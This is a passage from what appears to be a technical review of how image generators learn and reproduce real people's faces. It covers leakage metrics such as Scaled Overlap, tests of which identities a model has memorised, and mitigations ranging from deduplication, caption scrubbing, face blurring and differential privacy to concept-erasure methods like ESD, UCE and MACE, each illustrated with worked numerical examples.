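Borsukiewicz and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a comparison: are synthetic faces closer to real people than real people are to each other? For every synthetic face, they find the highest similarity to any photograph in the real collection. For every real photograph, they find the highest similarity to a photograph of somebody else in the same collection. Averaging over the five recognisers gives two sets of nearest-match scores. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, is

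SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

where f_S is the distribution of the synthetic scores and F_R(x) is the share of real scores below x. Put simply, SO is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic score is higher than a randomly chosen real one.

For example, if the four real scores are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, synthetic scores of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 exceed 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4 of them, respectively. The average of these shares is 1/2, so SO is 50. Synthetic scores of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.65 exceed 3/4, 3/4 and all of the real scores, so SO is about 83.

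The neutral value is 50 because two identical distributions produce it. In that case f_S is the derivative of F_R, so the integral of F_R × F_R′ is ½F_R², which gives ½ as F_R rises from 0 to 1. The size of the real collection has little effect on the result, because a bigger collection raises the nearest-match scores of both real and synthetic faces.

The researchers calculated SO for single pictures and for identities. For the identity version, they averaged the embeddings of all pictures of one person, real or synthetic, which removes much of the effect of pose and lighting. Of the 36 pairings of a synthetic dataset with a real collection, three exceeded 50 at the identity level:

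- CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M.
- SFace2 scored 68.5 against CASIA-WebFace.
- IDNet scored 57.1 against CASIA-WebFace.

In each case the real collection had contributed to the generator, so the phantom leakage disappeared. At the level of single pictures, only CemiFace exceeded 50, with 53.7. Few synthetic pictures closely resembled a particular photograph, but the people in them could still resemble real people. A filter that checks only for copied photographs would miss this leakage.

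CemiFace also shows that real identities can come from sources other than training photographs. Its generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but its makers used embeddings of people in WebFace4M to specify which identities to generate, and the high score came from WebFace4M. Five of the 55 pictures for each CemiFace identity were copies of real photographs. Without them, the identity-level score was still 89, but the score for single pictures fell to 49. An audit limited to the generator's training photographs would have produced a score of 44.4 and flagged no problem.

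However, a score below 50 does not show that a dataset is free of leakage. DCFace scored 43.4 against a collection that its generator had used, while IDiffFace scored 47.6 against one that its generator had not used. Mislabelled photographs can also hide leakage. If one person appears under two names in the real collection, the software counts two pictures of that person as a very close match between strangers, which raises the baseline. For this reason, the researchers suggest a limit slightly below 50.

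The measure also doesn't protect individuals. When the researchers mixed real photographs into HyperFace, SO rose in proportion to the share they added. HyperFace started at 14.7 against WebFace4M for single pictures. If one picture in a hundred were a perfect likeness of someone in WebFace4M, the score would rise to at most 15.6, far below the warning level. The researchers recommend checking the closest pairs by eye and using several recognisers to find the affected people. The method also requires the real photographs, so makers of large commercial generators could run it themselves, but outsiders often can't because the makers don't disclose the photographs.

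### How many different faces a generator can make

If a generator could produce only a limited number of distinguishable people, it might be possible to check them all. In 2023, Boddeti and colleagues estimated an upper limit on that number, which they call biometric capacity. They represented faces as embeddings of equal length, which lie on the surface of a sphere in 512-dimensional space. All the generator's faces together cover a large cap on that sphere, and the pictures of one person cover a small one. Dividing the area of the large cap by that of the small one gives the upper limit.

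In two dimensions, the caps are arcs of a circle. If all faces span an angle of 2θ, one person's pictures span 2φ, and a margin δ depends on the match threshold, then

capacity = (θ + δ) / (φ + δ)

With θ = 80°, φ = 10° and δ = 10°, for instance, the capacity is 4.5 people. In 512 dimensions, the area of a cap grows roughly as the 511th power of the sine of its half-angle, so a small difference between the angles can mean a very large capacity. If the sine for the whole population is 2.8 per cent larger than the sine for one person, the ratio of the cap areas is about 1.3 million. If it is 3.8 per cent larger, the ratio is about 190 million. Small errors in measuring the angles can therefore greatly change the estimated capacity.

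The estimated limit for StyleGAN3, a face generator that predates the current diffusion models, was 1.43 million people at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, about 18,000 at 1 per cent and 562 at 10 per cent. The researchers measured the spread of the population from 50,000 generated faces. They could not measure the spread of one person's pictures in the same way, because StyleGAN3 has no direct control for generating the same person again, so they used a value from real photographs in LFW. The estimate changed when they used other photographs.

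Each StyleGAN3 face would have about 5,600 real doubles (8 billion people divided by 1.43 million) only if real people were spread evenly over the same region as the generated faces, which nobody has shown. The limit of 1.43 million distinguishable faces is also probably loose. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, two strangers match once in a thousand comparisons, roughly as if people fell evenly into a thousand groups. Faces evidently cluster, so far fewer than 1.43 million may be distinguishable in practice. The number also depends on what one recogniser can separate at one threshold, and a mother can tell apart many faces that the software would match.

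The estimate implies that, at this setting, StyleGAN3 cannot give each of 8 billion users a face that the recogniser would distinguish from all the others. It does not show how often a generated face resembles a real person, and it does not cover newer generators, whose users can change a face with a few words.

### Other judges of likeness

Instead of comparing embeddings, many researchers use a celebrity classifier, a network that assigns each face to one of a fixed list of famous people. It is convenient for checking whether a prompt for a listed actor produces that actor. For anyone else it can be misleading, because it usually has to assign the face to someone on the list. Suppose the list has three people and a stranger's face gets raw scores of 2, 0 and 0. The usual softmax formula turns these into probabilities of 79, 11 and 11 per cent (rounded), so the stranger looks like a fairly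 confident match for the first celebrity. Judging likeness normally requires software that can also reject a face that belongs to nobody on the list. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) calls this open search and distinguishes it from closed retrieval, which is what a celebrity classifier does.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can rate how much two people resemble each other on a scale from 1 to 5. It can consider hair, build, clothing and tattoos as well as the face, and explain its rating. But the false match rate for a rating of 4 is unknown until someone measures it, and the rating may change with the wording of the question. The model may also rate two different men as similar because they are wearing the same football shirt. To measure how often such errors happen, a tester should give the model many pairs of different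 people who resemble each other in age, sex, hair and clothing, and count how often it rates them 4 or more. The tester also needs pairs that show the same person in different clothes.

Human judges are useful because promises about likeness concern what people recognise. But people who don't know the person shown are not especially good at comparing photographs. Kim and colleagues describe research from 2007 in which algorithms beat the average person at matching pairs of faces, particularly easy pairs. They also describe research from 2010 in which an algorithm was more accurate than thousands of customs inspectors on straightforward comparisons. Software has improved enormously since then, and a good recogniser is now probably better than a stranger at judging whether two clear photographs show the same person. Strangers are more useful for applying a standard like California's naked-eye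 test.

People who know the person depicted are best placed to judge whether the picture would cause trouble in that person's life. They know how the face looks from the side or when laughing, and how it looked ten years ago. They may recognise a caricature that face-recognition software would reject, or dismiss a picture that the software scores highly because the expression is wrong. But they are also easy to influence, and a friend who is asked "Is this Marta?" will look for Marta. A fairer test mixes the disputed picture with generated faces of the same age, sex and general appearance, and asks friends whether they recognise anyone. If eight out of ten name Marta for the disputed picture and none do for the others, that is strong evidence of a likeness.

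Asking a person's friends whether they recognise a generated face is slow and requires that person's cooperation, so makers of generators can't do it for millions of pictures. They can use it to calibrate face-matching software. A maker could recruit a few hundred volunteers, generate pictures that resemble them to varying degrees, and ask their friends whom they recognise. It could then set the software's threshold based on the share of recognised pictures the software misses, rather than on a false match rate from passport-style photographs. The volunteers would need to vary in ethnicity, sex and age, since a threshold that works for Polish men may fail for Nigerian women.

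### Recognising someone without the face

A face recogniser normally analyses only a cropped face, so it can miss identifying features that a viewer can see elsewhere in the picture. The Taiwanese model who complained about Life8's advertisements could point to his tattoos as well as his eyes. NIST tests tattoo and voice recognition separately from face recognition, as Grother notes, so a good result in the face tests is no evidence that software would have recognised the tattoos. Scars, moles and other facial marks may affect an embedding, but Kim and colleagues point out that recognisers blend such features together, making it difficult to tell which ones led to a match.

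Setting and captions can matter even more. A vague picture of a bald man with a whistle could be almost anyone. But if the picture shows a small town's football ground and the caption reads "our referee", everyone in the town may know who it is. The caption may also make them see a resemblance they would otherwise have missed. The generator's maker usually doesn't see captions that users add later, so no test of the generator can fully account for them.

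A tester can measure how much these cues contribute by showing people who know the referee three versions of a picture: the cropped face, the whole image, and the whole image with a caption. Different viewers should see each version, because recognising him in one would influence their answers to the others. If 10 per cent of viewers recognise him from the face, 40 per cent from the whole image and 90 per cent with the caption, a face filter would address only a small part of the problem. The tester should also put the same caption under a picture of another bald man. If viewers name the referee just as often, the caption is identifying him and the generated face adds nothing.

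### Which promises can be measured

A promise not to depict named public figures is the easiest to test, because the tester compares each generated face with photographs of only one person and can use a strict false match rate. The tester should also compare those photographs with faces generated from similar prompts that contain no name, to measure how much resemblance arises by chance. The findings apply only to the people and prompts tested.

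Testers can only partly measure promises about requests, consent and harm. When a user uploads a photograph, testers can compare the face in it with the generated one, but when a user describes someone in words, testers need volunteers who agree to be described and friends of those volunteers to judge the results. Face recognition software can help to identify who appears in a picture, but not whether that person consented or whether the picture defames them. Testers can count realistic nudity without matching faces.

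No test can confirm that a generator's faces resemble nobody alive. Even if a test could compare each face with photographs of everyone, a threshold loose enough to catch most likenesses would report thousands of matches for every face. A maker with access to its generator's training data could make the narrower promise that generated people are no closer to the people in that data than different real people are to each other. Scaled Overlap can test this for a whole collection of generated faces, but someone in the data would still need a separate check for their own likeness. A good result also would not reassure the nurse, whose photographs may never have been in the data.

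## Which people a model learns, and what changing the training data can do

One way to keep a generator from depicting real people is to keep it from learning their faces. This requires its maker to know whose faces a model has learned and how it learned them. The first large study of the subject looked more narrowly for copies of training photographs.

### Copied photographs and learned faces

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion for pictures that it reproduced almost exactly. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised picture and compared it with the training data. Their measure was

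distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of matching pixels, from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. A distance of up to 0.15 counted as a copy. They found 94 copies this way and another 15 or so by eye, for a total of 109. In 58 per cent of them, the main subject was a recognisable person.

The measure compares pixels, so it can miss even an identical face. Suppose two portraits are identical except that the background, half the picture, is 0.4 brighter in one. Their distance is √(0.5 × 0.16) = 0.28, too large to count as a copy. The recognisable Obama that Stable Diffusion drew was more than 0.3 from every training photograph, so it was not memorised under this definition, though the researchers noted that such pictures could still harm privacy. The total of 109 copies in 175 million images therefore doesn't measure how many people the model could draw.

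### Telling a learned face from an invented one

Alper and colleagues tested directly which people models had learned. They chose 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, from world-famous stars to people whose pages get little traffic, and collected one photograph of each. For each person, they also made up a "perturbed" name with similar spelling, to show what a model does with a name it cannot have learned. Two versions of SDXL and two of FLUX.1 then generated four images for every name, real or made up.

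The researchers converted each face into an embedding of length 1. Let e₁ to eₖ be the embeddings of the k images for one name, ē their average, ê that average rescaled to length 1, and r the embedding of the real photograph. Then

reference similarity = (1/k) Σ eᵢ · r = ē · r

dispersion = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

centroid similarity = the largest value of ê · ê′ over all other names

where ê′ is the rescaled average for another name. Reference similarity measures how much the generated faces look like the person, but it requires a photograph. The other two scores do not. A model that has learned a name should draw much the same face each time, giving low dispersion. For names it has not learned, it tends to fall back on generic faces, so the average face for one unknown name resembles the average for another and centroid similarity is high.

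Suppose embeddings have three entries and a model makes two pictures per name. For the first name, the pictures' embeddings are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the real photograph's is (1, 0, 0). The average of the two pictures is (0.7, 0.7, 0), so reference similarity is 0.7 and dispersion is 0.02. For the second name, the pictures' embeddings are (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8), and the real photograph's is (0, 1, 0). The average is (0, 0, 0.8), so reference similarity is 0 and dispersion is 0.36. If the rescaled average for a third name is (0, 0.28, 0.96), centroid similarity is 0.20 for the first name and 0.96 for the second. An auditor without either photograph could use dispersion and centroid similarity to guess correctly that the model had learned the first person's face and invented one for the second.

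In tests by Alper and colleagues, dispersion and centroid similarity only partly predicted reference similarity. They explained 58 per cent of its variation for the standard SDXL model (an R² of 0.58) and 33 to 44 per cent for the other three. The researchers also tested how well the two scores separated real names from made-up ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real name looks more "learned" than a randomly chosen made-up one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.86 for standard SDXL, rising to 0.95 for the better-known half of the people, and 0.77 to 0.79 for the other models.

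For the least famous tenth, AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to guessing. The researchers expected this, since a model that has not learned a person should treat the real name like a made-up one. But for the less famous half as a whole, AUC was 0.64 to 0.76. This suggests that the models had learned some fairly obscure people, whom a maker would miss by protecting only household names.

Models also differ in which people they learn. For the actress Casey Wilson, the SDXL models had reference similarities above 0.37 and the FLUX.1 models below 0.07. A maker therefore needs to test each model separately rather than reuse another model's list.

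The method works less well on models that produce little variety. SDXL-Turbo and one of the FLUX.1 models are distilled, or trained to work in fewer steps, which tends to make their pictures more alike. An invented face may then recur so consistently that it seems learned. Dispersion alone explained 55 per cent of the variation in reference similarity for standard SDXL but only 14 per cent for the distilled FLUX.1 model. Dispersion also cannot distinguish between people who share a name. Low dispersion for "Michael Jordan" suggests that the model has learned a face for that name, but a machine-learning researcher of that name cannot conclude that the face is his.

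The evidence is also weaker for some groups of people. The researchers estimate that 938 of the 1,269 people are White and 73 are Black, and that 757 are men. With the standard FLUX.1 model, R² was 0.44 for men and 0.15 for women. Reference similarity also matches human judgment better for some groups than others. When paid raters compared real and generated faces of 100 of the people, its correlation with their ratings was 0.74 for White people and 0.36 for Asian people. Fame is measured by traffic on English Wikipedia, so a film star known mainly in Indonesia may count as obscure. Alper and colleagues advise against treating the result for a single name as conclusive.

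### How many photographs it takes

A developer who could count the photographs of each person in the training data would still need to know how many are enough for a model to learn that person's likeness. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this number, which they call the imitation threshold, in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* The direct method would be to train a model repeatedly with different numbers of photographs of one person, which they estimated would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 photographs.

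Instead, they compared different people within existing models. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians who appear with widely varying frequency in LAION, the public collection of web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. They searched the captions for each person's name and used face-recognition software to discard pictures that didn't show that person. They then generated 1,000 pictures per person and measured their average similarity to the training photographs. After sorting the people by number of photographs, they used an algorithm to find the first point where the similarity scores jumped.

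| | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 photographs | 527 photographs |
| Politicians | 234 photographs | 369 photographs |

The researchers put the threshold at 200 to 600 images, a range that also covers their results for artists' styles. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and the threshold correctly predicted whether they would see a resemblance in 82.5 per cent of cases. That is good for an estimate of this kind, but a maker who relied on it would be wrong about roughly one celebrity in six.

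The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that people are interchangeable, so that a singer with 300 photographs shows what would happen to any other singer with 300. The second is that nothing else affects both the number of photographs and the resemblance. This is doubtful, because people who are photographed often may also have clearer pictures and more accurate captions. The third is that every photograph contributes equally to learning.

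The researchers' own exceptions cast doubt on the third assumption. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 of the pictures, well above the threshold, but the model drew her poorly. She is alone in only six of them, and other faces in a picture may make it harder for the model to link the name to the right face. Politicians had about twice as many solo photographs as celebrities, which may be why their threshold was lower. Other exceptions came from counting errors. Although only 172 pictures listed the actress Thandiwe Newton by that name, the model drew her well because another 12,177 listed her as "Thandie Newton".

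There may not be a sharp threshold. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), six volunteers judged whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 had accurately drawn 360 people. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of captions containing the person's name, so going from 10 captions to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An algorithm that looks for jumps can find one even in a gradual rise. But these researchers counted captions without checking who was in the pictures, and Verma and colleagues found that only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or style showed that person or style. Such noise could make a real jump look gradual. Until someone runs the direct experiment, a developer should treat 364 as a rough average, not a safe limit.

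A newer experiment shows that a model can learn a person from fewer photographs if they are repeated often enough during training. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open-weight generator fine-tuned on 12.6 million pictures plus 170 everyday photographs of a volunteer, which were repeated many times with captions in Chinese and English. Each training step included about one picture of him. His features began to appear after about 5,000 steps, and he was fully recognisable after 8,000 to 9,000. Because the tests used Chinese prompts, the paper counts only exposures with Chinese captions and puts the requirement at about 4,500, or about 26 per photograph.

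The experiment covered one man, and the team judged the likeness by eye. It also involved fine-tuning, whereas Verma and colleagues studied models' original training. Even so, 170 photographs is fewer than any of their four estimates for faces, and the volunteer was not famous. A developer therefore needs to know how many times each person's face will appear during training, as well as how many photographs of that person are in the data.

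By contrast, a model may learn little about a face that it is shown only a few times. Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *GenEAva*, fine-tuned SDXL on 1,080 face photographs in eight passes. They then generated 13,230 faces from prompts that gave age, sex, race and expression but no name. At a match threshold of 0.68, none matched anyone in the fine-tuning photographs or any of the 10,177 people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the researchers say was part of SDXL's original training data.

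However, that threshold was strict. Five participants compared 50 generated faces with the most similar CelebA photographs, and each judged between one and five of the pairs to show the same person. None of them judged any of the 50 pairs from the fine-tuning set to show the same person. The likenesses they saw may have come from SDXL's original training or from chance, since the closest face among 10,177 people will sometimes be a good lookalike.

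### Removing duplicate pictures

A big advantage of changing the training data is that users can reword a request to get past a prompt filter, but they can't make a model reproduce a face it never learned by rewording the request. However, the maker has to decide what to change before training, and correcting a mistake may mean training again.

The easiest measure is to remove duplicate pictures. Most of the copies that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion came from pictures that appeared at least 100 times in its training data, though they had deliberately searched among duplicates. To test this measure, they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and trained a new model on the rest. In about a million generated images, the new model reproduced 986 training pictures, 23 per cent fewer than the 1,280 reproduced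 by the original model. They expected a larger effect in models trained on web-scale data.

Removing duplicates takes computing time and little else. It helps most with someone known from a single photograph that hundreds of websites have copied, and much less with a head of government, who appears in thousands of different photographs. It cannot help if the model memorises a picture that appears only once. Nasr and colleagues tested 500 unusual pictures on Imagen, a Google model, and found three such cases, but they found none among 10,000 on Stable Diffusion.

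A maker could go further and limit how often each person appears in the training data. Captions alone would not be enough to enforce this limit, as Thandiwe Newton's case shows, so the maker would have to run face recognition on everyone in the data. That would create a new privacy problem, because the data includes millions of people who never agreed to it.

### Taking names out of captions

If no caption contains a person's name, the model is unlikely to link that name to a face. A developer can delete names from captions or have software write new captions that describe only what is visible, such as "a woman in a red coat". Alper and colleagues mention that users have speculated that one of these methods explains why FLUX.1 models draw celebrities poorly, but nobody has confirmed this.

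Deleting a list of names from captions is unreliable because people have nicknames, stage names and alternative spellings. A maker that removed "Thandiwe Newton" and left "Thandie Newton" would have removed about 1 per cent of the captions that name her. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1 also gives the two spellings almost the same representation (cosine similarity 0.96), so a prompt with the deleted spelling would probably still produce her face. Rewriting every caption avoids this problem, but only if the software that writes the new captions does not name people it recognises.

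This measure also prevents harmless uses, such as a teacher asking for Abraham Lincoln by name. Careless deletion would affect places and brands named after people, such as Washington or Ford.

Removing names from captions leaves the faces in the training pictures, and the captions can still tie those faces to an office or a role. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that descriptions alone can lead to a face the model has memorised. Removing names therefore works mainly against casual users who type a name and give up when they get a stranger.

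### Dropping or blurring faces

A developer can also hide the faces in the training pictures. The download software for CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web pictures, blurs every face that a detector finds. *DataComp* (2023), the paper by the collection's creators, reports that blurring had a negligible effect on the accuracy of models that recognise what is in a picture. It would harm a generator much more, because a generator learns to reproduce its training pictures and would presumably draw people with blurred faces.

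The detector also misses faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 100 million CommonPool pictures still show real faces after blurring. When CommonPool's creators tested the detector, it found 90.5 per cent of faces, compared with 93.8 per cent for a commercial Amazon product.

How much a 9.5 per cent miss rate matters depends on how often someone appears. A private person with ten photographs would have about one left unblurred, too few for most models to learn from. If Thandiwe Newton's 12,349 LAION pictures went through the same detector, about 1,170 would remain, more than twice the highest threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated for faces. Fewer of those would probably be useful, since detectors tend to miss faces that are small, dark or turned away. Still, blurring protects people with few photographs much better than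 famous people.

Anyone who downloads CommonPool's pictures can also switch off the face blurring. The software blurs faces using a published list of their positions, which would equally help someone who wanted to collect the faces.

Removing every picture that contains a person would be more thorough, because software that detects whole bodies can find people whose faces a face detector misses. It would also limit the product more than any other option. The generator could still produce landscapes, furniture or patterns, but it would draw people badly if at all, which may be acceptable to a company that sells wallpaper designs.

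Some dataset publishers leave removal to the people affected. The website that distributes CommonPool lets people search for their pictures and ask for removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that people must first know they are in the data. Taking a picture off the list also does not delete it from existing copies or from models trained on them, and people had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. When someone found their medical records in LAION and asked for their removal, one of LAION's creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

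### Licensed and synthetic pictures

A maker can train on pictures it has permission to use instead of cleaning up web data. Adobe and Getty Images have both marketed generators since 2023 as trained on licensed pictures. However, a licence to use a photograph does not stop the model from learning the face in it.

The likenesses a model learns depend on who appears in the licensed collection. If a maker uses only advertising-style stock photographs and leaves out news pictures, few politicians or film stars will be in the data under their own names, which can remove the most common way to get a famous face from the model. This choice also excludes private people who have never posed for a stock photograph. A buyer should therefore ask whether the training data included editorial pictures, which agencies often sell alongside advertising-style ones.

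The people most at risk are then professional models, some of whom appear in hundreds of pictures. Captions rarely name them, but if one woman appears in a large share of the photographs labelled "call centre worker", the generator may learn to draw her when given that phrase. Her contract may allow the agency to sell her photographs for training without addressing new pictures that look like her. A maker that promised to depict people only with consent would need her permission for both the training and the new pictures.

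Licensed collections cost money and are smaller than the web, but size is less of an obstacle than it was. The Boogu team trained its base model on 208.62 million different pictures, compared with more than 5 billion in LAION, and reports results close to those of leading commercial systems. The theoretical computing cost was about $400,000, which does not indicate what licences would cost, since not all of the pictures came from licensed sources.

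Synthetic training pictures, which another generator produces, can still show real people. If that generator can draw a famous actor, some of its pictures may show him, and the new model can learn his face from them. Real faces can also enter through the embeddings that specify whom to draw, as they did in CemiFace. So a maker has to check the system that produced the pictures as well as the pictures themselves.

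### Privacy for one picture and for one person

Differential privacy leaves the data alone and adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one picture. If two datasets differ by a single picture, then for any outcome,

chance of the outcome with the picture ≤ e^ε × chance without it

To see why this limit weakens for someone who appears in many pictures, let pₖ be the chance that a given prompt produces a recognisable face of one woman when the training data contain k photographs of her. Adding her photographs one at a time gives

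p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀

p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀

and so on, up to pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀. A bound of ε for one picture has become a bound of kε for the person. Suppose ε is 0.1, which is strict, and that the prompt would produce her face by chance once in a million times if the data contained no photographs of her.

| Photographs of her | e^(kε) | Highest chance that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
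| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 2.2 per cent |
| 364 | about 6 million billion | no limit |

In the last row, the guarantee no longer rules anything out, though the model will not necessarily draw her. Differential privacy for single pictures therefore protects a private person who appears a few times but gives almost no protection to a celebrity.

To protect people equally, the maker has to limit the combined influence of all the pictures of each person. This requires knowing which pictures show the same person, which again means running face recognition on the whole dataset, and group photographs count towards several people. Protecting people equally also requires more noise. A maker who limited each picture's influence separately would need an ε of about 0.0003 to give someone with 364 photographs the protection that ε = 0.1 gives a single picture.

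Researchers have begun to work on guarantees for whole identities. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) tests a system that repeatedly blends a face with those of randomly chosen donors. A statistical audit needs many results for each person, so the researchers ran the five-step process 200 times for each of 100 people. They tested face blending, not the training of a generator, but the numbers give an idea of how much work it takes to check a guarantee about individuals.

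Differential privacy can also make training fail. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 in 2023, training failed every time, even with ε at about 50. That setting gives no meaningful privacy, since it allows one picture to multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 5 billion trillion. Other researchers had by then trained small diffusion models this way without much loss of quality. But a developer that wants its generator to draw some famous people accurately cannot also give those people strong privacy, because drawing them well depends on learning from their photographs.

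### Faces that arrive after training

None of these measures controls what happens once the model is finished. A user can still give it a reference photograph of someone, and the better the model preserves the features in that photograph, the less it matters whether it learned the person during training. A model that can draw realistic faces can also produce one that resembles a real person by chance.

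With open weights, users can also teach the model new people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found thousands of publicly shared models of individuals, and many of their makers said they had needed as few as 20 photographs. Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs hundreds to learn a person in its original training. Many private people have posted at least 20 pictures of themselves online. A developer that carefully removes a schoolteacher's photographs from its training data protects her on its own hosted service, provided that the service does not accept reference photographs. If the developer also publishes the weights, a former pupil who has her holiday photographs can train the model to depict her.

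## Erasing a named person from an image model

If an actor objects to a generator's pictures of her after its release, removing her photographs from the training data would mean training the model again. Concept erasure takes less computation. It changes the finished model, or the way its maker runs it, so that the model stops producing a chosen subject. Researchers call this identity unlearning when the subject is one person's likeness. The people to erase are the target identities, and the people the model should still depict as before are the retained identities. Collateral damage is any harm the change does to pictures of other people or things.

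Most methods aim to break the link between a name and a face. A developer can retrain some of the model's weights, calculate new weights directly, or leave the weights alone and correct the values the model computes each time it runs.

### Fine-tuning a model away from a face

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It needs no photographs of the target, because the original model supplies everything the training requires. The developer keeps a frozen copy of that model and gets two noise estimates from it for the same noisy picture x, one with the person's name as the prompt and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the name's contribution. ESD then trains the edited model, whenever it receives the name, to produce

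training target = ε(x) − η × [ε(x, name) − ε(x)]

where ε is the frozen model's estimate and η sets the strength. Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen model estimates 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the name. With η = 1, the edited model learns to produce 0.3. It moves away from the face by as much as the original moved towards it.

This target pushes the picture away from one face without specifying another. Many later methods name a replacement. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, give the general form of their loss, which for one man and one retained person is

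loss = ‖ε′(x, name) − ε(x, "a man")‖² + ‖ε′(x, other name) − ε(x, other name)‖²

where ε′ is the edited model's estimate. The first term shrinks as prompts with the name come to produce an unspecified man, and the second shrinks as pictures of the retained person return to normal.

Pham and colleagues argue that training on the bare name is too narrow, because users' prompts also describe scenes. They trained on 20 prompts per celebrity, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", each paired with a version that put a generic man in the same scene. Moderately detailed prompts worked best. Very long ones, with a bridge, a sunrise and a second man, weakened the part of the training signal that concerned Cavill.

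A developer can also fine-tune only the text encoder. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs prompts that contain the name with similar prompts that don't. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to identify which prompts contain the name from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the encoder's output for the nameless prompts close to the original encoder's. Training takes about 5 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 40 minutes for ESD.

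### Calculating the new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, replaces training with a calculation. Each cross-attention layer contains matrices that turn a token's embedding into a key or a value. Let W be one of these matrices, c an embedding and v the output that the developer wants for it. For an erased name, v is the output that W now gives for "a person". For a retained name, v is simply Wc, the present output. UCE looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises

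Σ ‖W′c − v‖²

over all the names on both lists. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Σ 2(W′c − v)cᵀ = 0. Rearranging gives

W′ = (Σ vcᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ)⁻¹

A tiny example shows both the method and its weakness. Suppose embeddings have two entries, one for being a person and one for being a particular actor. "A person" is (1, 0) and the actor's name is (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let W leave embeddings unchanged. The developer wants the actor's name to give (1, 0) and "a person" to go on giving (1, 0). With semicolons separating the rows of each matrix,

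Σ vcᵀ = [1 1; 0 0] + [1 0; 0 0] = [2 1; 0 0]

Σ ccᵀ = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 0; 0 0] = [2 1; 1 1]

W′ = [2 1; 0 0] × [1 −1; −1 2] = [1 0; 0 0]

The new matrix sets the second entry to zero, so the actor's name now has the same effect as "a person". But it also turns the embedding of a colleague's name from (1, 0.5) into (1, 0), so the model can no longer produce his face from his name either.

The developer can add the colleague to the retained list, with (1, 0.5) as the desired output. The same formula then gives W′ = [1 0; 1/6 0], which turns all three inputs into (1, 1/6), the wrong output for each. The colleague's input lies halfway between those for "a person" and the actor, so any matrix that gives those two the same output must give it to the colleague too. The text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, which leaves far more room to avoid such conflicts, but each additional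 name makes them more likely.

### Many people at once

MACE, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, was built for long lists. It works in three stages:

1. A text encoder spreads information about a name to the words around it, so "photo" in a prompt about an actor carries a trace of the actor. MACE calculates new cross-attention weights that make those words behave as they would beside a generic term.
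2. For each person, it trains a separate LoRA adapter on generated pictures. Segmentation software marks where the person is, and training reduces the attention that this region pays to the name.
3. It merges all the adapters through another least-squares calculation, because simply adding them together would let one person's edit disturb another's.

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the collateral damage to how earlier calculations change the model's weights. UCE in effect adds a correction to each matrix, which alters both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment with pictures of a cat, halving the weights made little difference, rotating all the columns together changed the subject, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. Their method, OCE, therefore multiplies each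 matrix by a single rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. It also treats the erased names as a group instead of mapping each one to its own exact target, which reduces conflicts between them.

### Correcting the model each time it runs

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model processes a prompt. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of the model's internal numbers as a much longer list with only a few nonzero entries. Those entries often correspond to features a person can interpret, which makes it easier to change one feature at a time.

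Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, attach a sparse autoencoder to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compare the average sparse list for prompts that name the target with the average for prompts that name other people, and keep the 48 features that best separate the two. The difference between the averages on those features, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. For each token with sparse list z, the software then calculates

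α = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

z′ = z − s × α × d

where μ is the average for the other people and s, from 0 to 1, is the strength. If the tokens in a prompt score 5, 0.2 and −1 along d, then at full strength they end up at 0, 0 and −1. A token that strongly evokes the target gets a large correction and one that does not gets none. Older steering methods subtract the same amount everywhere, so at high strength they damage words that have nothing to do with the target.

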